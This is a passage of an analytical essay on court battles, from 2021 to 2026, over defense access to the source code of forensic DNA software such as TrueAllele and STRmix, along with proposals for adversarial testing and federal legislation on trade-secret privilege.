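Hudson County prosecutors asked the court to reconsider on February 16, 2021. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code ruling* (2021), they argued that testing had found the errors in the other programs, that forensic scientists had denounced the PCAST report, and that the judges had wrongly dismissed rulings from other states. Their point about PCAST has limited force because the critics they cited included the FBI, which depends on forensic evidence, and because a developer's stake in its own studies is a problem whatever one thinks of the report.

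The Appellate Division refused to reconsider on March 2. Two days later a justice of the Supreme Court of New Jersey stayed the decision while prosecutors sought leave to appeal. The Attorney General supported them and warned that lawyers were already using the ruling in other kinds of cases. Defense lawyers in a child pornography case had cited *Pickett* in requests for software unrelated to DNA. On April 9 the Supreme Court, in *State v. Pickett* (2021), denied leave to appeal and refused a further stay. This left the Appellate Division's ruling in force, but the Supreme Court gave no view on the merits.

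The trial court, part of the Superior Court of New Jersey, had already issued its *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets* on March 1. The order appears to follow the California model that the appeal judges had praised. Experts must sign an undertaking and cannot work for a competitor. They may use the code only for this case, and their duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends. The Markup reported in March that the defense had won an electronic copy of the code that it could run and test.

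There seems to be no public record of what any review of TrueAllele's code in *Pickett* found, or of how the prosecution ended. Cybergenetics' list of events in the case stops in March 2021. The decision gave defendants in New Jersey a way to get access to the code, but it has produced no known evidence about whether the code is sound.

Defense lawyers in the state have since challenged the other two programs. They contested FST in *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*, which the Appellate Division decided in January 2022, and STRmix in *State v. Caneiro*. Caneiro's lawyers have asked for more than Pickett's did. They argue that independent specialists must formally verify the software, and that neither tests on samples with known contributors nor a code review by a defense expert can replace that verification.

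### Courts outside New Jersey

Lafon Ellis, the defendant in the federal gun case in Pittsburgh with the ratio of 21.4 trillion, had subpoenaed Cybergenetics for its code. Three weeks after the New Jersey ruling in *Pickett*, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ordered disclosure under a protective order. She called the analysis in *Pickett* persuasive and noted that the DNA evidence was central to the case against Ellis.

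Few other judges seem to have followed. Cybergenetics' list, which omits *Ellis*, includes later refusals by trial judges in Pennsylvania in October 2021 and Georgia in February 2026. New York's highest court also rejected a demand for TrueAllele's code in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). In the federal courts, the Sixth Circuit held STRmix reliable in 2021. Fasciale had cited the earlier trial ruling in that case as support for independent review. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that a trial judge had wrongly admitted STRmix evidence without a *Daubert* hearing, but its decision is not binding precedent.

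The most important contrary ruling came in March 2026 from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele produced a ratio of 11.5 trillion for DNA on the gun. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) held for the court that TrueAllele was reliable enough for trial and that Anderson did not need the source code to challenge it. Anderson's lawyers had conceded that the software was tested, peer-reviewed and published, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*.

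Anderson's lawyers had the algorithm, a log of code changes and bug fixes, and the use of a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. Cybergenetics had also run the data from his case through five other programs, which gave similar ratios. Although the vendor chose and ran that comparison, it is still good evidence about Anderson's sample, because separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same error. Bove's suggestion that the defense could have studied the other programs' source code is less helpful, because that code could not reveal a mistake in TrueAllele's.

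Bove and Fasciale disagreed about which experts have to accept the software. Fasciale included computer scientists, whereas Bove counted only specialists in forensic DNA identification. They also differed over Perlin's part in the research. By the time of Anderson's hearing there were 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those eight. Bove thought this mattered little because anonymous scientists had reviewed the papers. But peer reviewers do not normally repeat a study or inspect a program's code, so their approval isn't the independent testing that PCAST wanted.

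The two judges also answered different legal questions. Fasciale decided what a defendant could obtain before an admissibility ruling, while Bove decided whether the evidence was admissible without the code. "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device," Bove wrote, pointing to the separate rules that require prosecutors to disclose evidence. He did not hold that trade secret privilege justified withholding the code, so his decision does not affect Wexler's main legal claim. But it makes her practical goal harder to reach in federal court, since prosecutors can now argue that a chance to test the program is enough.

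Bove also described the review in *Ellis*, where defense experts examined TrueAllele's code with less access than they wanted, and Ellis pleaded guilty. One of those experts later testified for Anderson. The defense offered evidence that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 in TrueAllele, but the expert who had seen the code did not identify a specific error in the program. Bove noted that Anderson could have asked for relief from the *Ellis* protective order to present any such finding, but had not.

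This is weak evidence that the experts found nothing serious, because they had only partial access and the order restricted what they could say about the code. Wexler's preferred remedy let Ellis's experts see the code while keeping it secret, but it also meant that other defendants and scientists outside the case learned almost nothing from the review.

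## From reading code to testing software, 2021 to 2026

Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, argues that the source code defendants demand is irrelevant because scientists learn whether a program is reliable by running it on data. In a January 2022 court filing, *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, he pointed out that TrueAllele's validation studies had not used the code. He wrote that laboratories also rely on Excel and the FBI's DNA database software, whose code people generally can't read. He quoted STRmix's developers, who had written that they always found coding errors by looking at the program's output.

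The comparison with Excel is weak because people can check a spreadsheet's sum by hand but not a likelihood ratio. Perlin's declaration also describes a fault that common kinds of test may miss. In February 2014, when four of TrueAllele's eight peer-reviewed studies were already in print, Cybergenetics changed how the program calculated its final ratio. The earlier calculation could understate the ratio by a factor of about ten. An understatement favors the suspect, and a program that makes one can still separate contributors from strangers very well, so a study that measures only this separation would probably miss the problem.

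Two months later, in his talk *Innovation and Transparency for Reliable Forensic Software* at Santa Clara University's law school, Perlin (2022) called requests for code a "gambit" to suppress good evidence. He complained that the people who make them never mention testing the program on data. But Abebe and colleagues note that Upturn, the nonprofit that supported Pickett, had already argued in court that defense teams should be able to run such software.

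Wexler and her five co-authors on that 2022 paper accept part of Perlin's argument. They write that reading code can uncover programming mistakes and show whether a program implements its stated model, but that an expert who cannot also run the program may learn little about its error rates. They disagree with Perlin about who should choose the tests, and want the defense to do it. The people who design a validation study, even if they are independent of the vendor, pick its samples before anyone knows what the sample in a future case will look like.

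### Testing on samples like the defendant's

They call their method robust adversarial testing. Let Z be the set of all possible inputs to a program A, and let Q be a distribution over Z, which here means a particular kind of sample, such as two-person mixtures. In practice a set of test samples stands in for Q. The function check(A, Q) returns Pass if the program performs acceptably on that kind of sample and Fail if it does not. The defense picks the check, and it also picks a family F of distributions that resemble its case. The program passes only if:

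check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

A good average therefore cannot make up for bad results on one relevant group. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has tested a program 1,000 times. An error is a ratio above 1 for someone who did not contribute, and the defense sets the maximum error rate at 5%.

| Test samples | Tests | Errors | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person mixtures | 900 | 9 | 1% | Pass |
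| Four-person mixtures | 100 | 20 | 20% | Fail |
| All mixtures | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% | Pass |

A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that the program errs less than 3% of the time. If the sample in the case came from four people, the 20% figure would be much more informative, and the program would fail.

To build F, the defense starts with the samples from existing validation studies and lists the features of its own sample. If its sample contained 100 picograms of DNA, one test group might be every mixture with 95 to 105 picograms. Another might be every mixture with the same number of contributors, and a third might match on both features. The defense can also choose a check on the size of the ratios, such as whether ratios above 1,000 turn up for more than one in 1,000 people who did not contribute.

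This method answers a question that code review cannot, and it would have suited Perlin's stated principles. But Abebe and colleagues present it as a framework without trying it on a real program, and it would face several practical difficulties.

Test data are scarce. The NIST review identified more than 20 factors that affect these programs' performance. Twenty factors yield 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three, but the public PROVEDIt database has only several hundred mixtures of two to four people, so many groups of tests that closely match a defendant's sample will be small or empty. Under the 2022 proposal, a program fails if the group is too small to estimate its performance with confidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, a laboratory would need 59 tests without an error to show that the error rate is below 5%. A program that had never made a mistake could therefore fail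 because it had not been tested enough. Wexler and her co-authors accept this because they regard missing data as a possible sign that the software has not been validated for the case.

The defense could also choose unfair tests. An expert who knew which samples the program gets wrong could select only those. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that prosecutors could have irrelevant tests excluded under the ordinary rules of evidence. They do not say how a judge should decide when the two sides disagree about relevance.

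Even if the defense chooses its test samples honestly, testing many groups of them can make a program with an acceptable error rate appear to fail. Suppose a program's true error rate is 3%, and the defense tests it on groups of 100 samples with an error limit of 5%. By chance alone, the program would exceed the limit in about 8% of groups. Across 20 separate groups, the probability of at least one failure would be about 81%. A court that adopted the method would need to correct for this, or to cap the number of groups and make the defense name them before seeing any results.

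Most defense lawyers lack the training to test the software themselves, and Abebe and colleagues note that the law is unclear about when poor defendants can get a state-funded expert. They suggest that academics write ready-made affidavits about known weaknesses in each program and build testing tools that a defense office could use with its own case details. They also want governments to pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices, modeled on the Digital Forensics Unit of New York's Legal Aid Society, the organization where Wexler once held her fellowship.

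### What the vendors' terms allow

The 2022 method requires a defense team to run the program on public mixtures from outside the case. The defense license from STRmix (2024) seems to rule this out. Under the license, an expert can use the program free for 60 days, but only on data from the case and with settings the laboratory has already established. The expert also cannot share results, including benchmark tests, outside the defense team without the company's written approval.

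Cybergenetics offers more. Perlin states in his declaration that opposing experts can use the online version of TrueAllele at no charge and process their own case or validation data. Cybergenetics' *Access to TrueAllele Casework Software by Legal Teams* (2023) gives an expert three months of access. A defense expert can also ask to inspect the code under supervision, on a computer that the company supplies, but must pay the full cost. All of this is at the company's "sole discretion", and Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Nondisclosure and Confidentiality Agreement* (2023) restricts the use of protected information to the pending case. An expert who found a fault in the code could not publish it without the company's consent.

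These policies show why switching from code to testing does not settle the argument about trade secrets, since a vendor can withhold an executable too. In *People v. Lopez* (2015), a New York judge refused to order disclosure of an executable copy of FST for defense testing because the program was "proprietary". In *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, a presentation to a National Academies committee, Wexler (2024) used the case as her example of what is wrong with the trade secret privilege. Perlin's position that testing is enough is much more persuasive when the defense can test the software, and in *Chubbs* his company had priced an executable at $60,000.

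### The refused research license

Researchers outside a criminal case have had more trouble getting the software than defense experts have. Wexler and colleagues at Berkeley tried to buy a research license for TrueAllele. On March 24, 2021, Ria David replied for Cybergenetics to Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who later became first author of the testing paper: "Cybergenetics does not provide research licenses." Wexler (2024) quoted the reply and attached the email in *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler*, a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

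Ten months after the refusal, Perlin stated in a declaration that TrueAllele was available to crime laboratories and "other interested parties" for a base fee of $40,000. But Cybergenetics' *End-User License Agreement for TrueAllele Technology* allows users to run the software only on data they generate, and only for forensic casework and in-house training and validation, so a university group that paid the fee could not run it on public test mixtures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in a passage Wexler quotes that developers and law enforcement agencies had done most of the studies of this software. Restrictions like those in the license may help explain that finding.

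In its reply, Cybergenetics ruled out research licenses for everyone, not just the group that included Wexler. It might have doubted that group's neutrality, because Wexler had criticized the company's secrecy in print since 2015.

Wexler told the senators that company representatives had for years testified that TrueAllele was subject to "a peer review process", while the company stopped independent researchers from examining it. The contrast is a little unfair, because she and Perlin mean different things by peer review. In his declaration, Perlin means review by a journal, which TrueAllele's published studies went through. Wexler includes independent testing of the program, and she asked Congress to write that meaning into law. She argues more convincingly that a scientist who doubts a published result cannot repeat the study without the program.

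In *People v Wakefield*, New York's highest court accepted a different kind of access as sufficient (DiFiore, 2022). It held that the trial judge had not abused his discretion when he found TrueAllele's method generally accepted and admitted its results. The court reasoned, in a passage that Wexler quotes, that independent validation was available "in the form of a free trial", which a user could run on a known sample. It also considered two validation studies by the New York State Police laboratory, which included mixtures of DNA from up to four people.

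The free trial is useful to a defendant, but it provides no evidence about the program's performance until someone runs a test. The police studies are real evidence, but a police laboratory is a potential customer and a defense expert works for one side, so neither meets the PCAST standard of a group with no stake in the outcome. Thirteen months before the decision, Cybergenetics had refused a license to academics who wanted to do an independent study.

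The court also held that Wakefield was not entitled to the source code, either for the *Frye* hearing or to confront the witnesses against him. A concurring opinion suggested that a judge could grant access under a protective order in a later case, and New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes that question as still open.

### What Wexler asked for in 2024

In her Senate testimony on January 24, 2024, Wexler asked Congress to require vendors to let independent researchers audit AI tools used in criminal cases, among which she included probabilistic genotyping. She also asked it to bar both prosecution and defense from using a trade secret privilege to block relevant evidence. The trade secret's owner could seek a protective order instead.

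To enforce the first request, she proposed letting police agencies spend federal grants on such a tool only if its vendor makes it available to independent researchers. She called this "far more modest and practical" than requiring all such technology to be open source or having judges exclude it. That is fair, because open-source rules would end a vendor's secrecy, and exclusion would take the evidence away from prosecutors and from defendants it might clear. The research access she and Abebe sought would let outsiders run the program while its code stayed secret.

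It would also avoid much of Perlin's concern about protective orders, because a researcher who has only the executable has much less to leak. Perlin argues in his declaration that no remedy can restore a secret once it has leaked, and that courts usually just reimburse legal fees after a breach. Wexler addressed the general concern in her testimony, saying that an owner could sue a lawyer who leaked a secret and that the lawyer would also risk professional discipline and criminal contempt.

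Her testimony does not specify, however, how much a vendor could charge researchers or whether it could veto publication. A vendor that offered researchers a license with STRmix's rule on benchmark results would provide access but still control what the public learned.

In a presentation to the National Academies' Committee on Law and Justice on March 13, 2024, Wexler proposed a second condition for federal funding. Besides giving independent reviewers access to their tools, vendors would have to waive any privilege to withhold relevant evidence entirely. She wanted federal agencies to apply the same conditions when they buy software. The waiver matters because her model statute would abolish the privilege only "in criminal proceedings in the United States courts", which would leave state rules in place. A condition on grants to state and local police could reach vendors whose software produces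 evidence for state cases such as *Chubbs*, *Pickett* and *Wakefield*.

### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

In 2019, Representative Mark Takano of California introduced the bill that Wexler recommended to Congress, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act. Berkeley Law's *Pushing Toward Forensic Fairness* (2020) credits research by Wexler and her colleague Andrea Roth with prompting it. The bill would have ended the trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases and guaranteed defendants a working version of the software and the data needed to reproduce its results, so from the start it covered testing as well as disclosure.

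Takano reintroduced the bill in 2021. Wexler consulted on that version, as she disclosed in her Brookings article that year. In her Senate testimony, she cites the 2021 bill as a model without repeating the disclosure.

The bill went further than Wexler's testimony. Takano explained the 2021 version at a Brookings panel, according to Governing, a magazine on state and local government. The government would write testing standards for forensic algorithms, federal investigators could use only programs tested against those standards, and courts could admit results only from those programs. This is close to the exclusion that Wexler later contrasted with her more modest proposal. Her testimony was still consistent with that proposal, because the only part of the bill it cited for the Senate to copy was the subsection on the privilege.

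Takano and Representative Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania introduced a third version in February 2024. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers try again for US bill that opens forensic black boxes* predicted it would fail like the first two because Republicans controlled the House. The bill never gained enough support to pass, according to The Hill's *How AI risks creating a ‘black box’*. The 2024 version expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

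### The 2026 chapter

Wexler returned to the privilege in April 2026 with a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Technologies in Courts*. The abstract of Wexler (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, keeps the central claim of her 2018 article and her main reasons for it.

Much of the wording is also the same. In 2018 Wexler wrote that "machine learning and other computer systems" guide outcomes from policing to parole, and in 2026 the phrase is "AI tools and other technologies". The new abstract does not mention *Pickett* or any other case, and it does not discuss research access, the first of her two requests to the Senate. The handbook gives the argument a wider audience. Its 72 authors come from 25 countries, according to the Law Institute of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences (2026), whose researchers led the project.

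Wexler still writes that debates about these technologies "have overlooked a crucial issue: ownership". That complaint was reasonable in 2018 but outdated by 2026. By then, appellate judges in New Jersey and New York had ruled on access to TrueAllele's code, Takano had introduced his bill three times, and Wexler herself had put the issue before the Senate.
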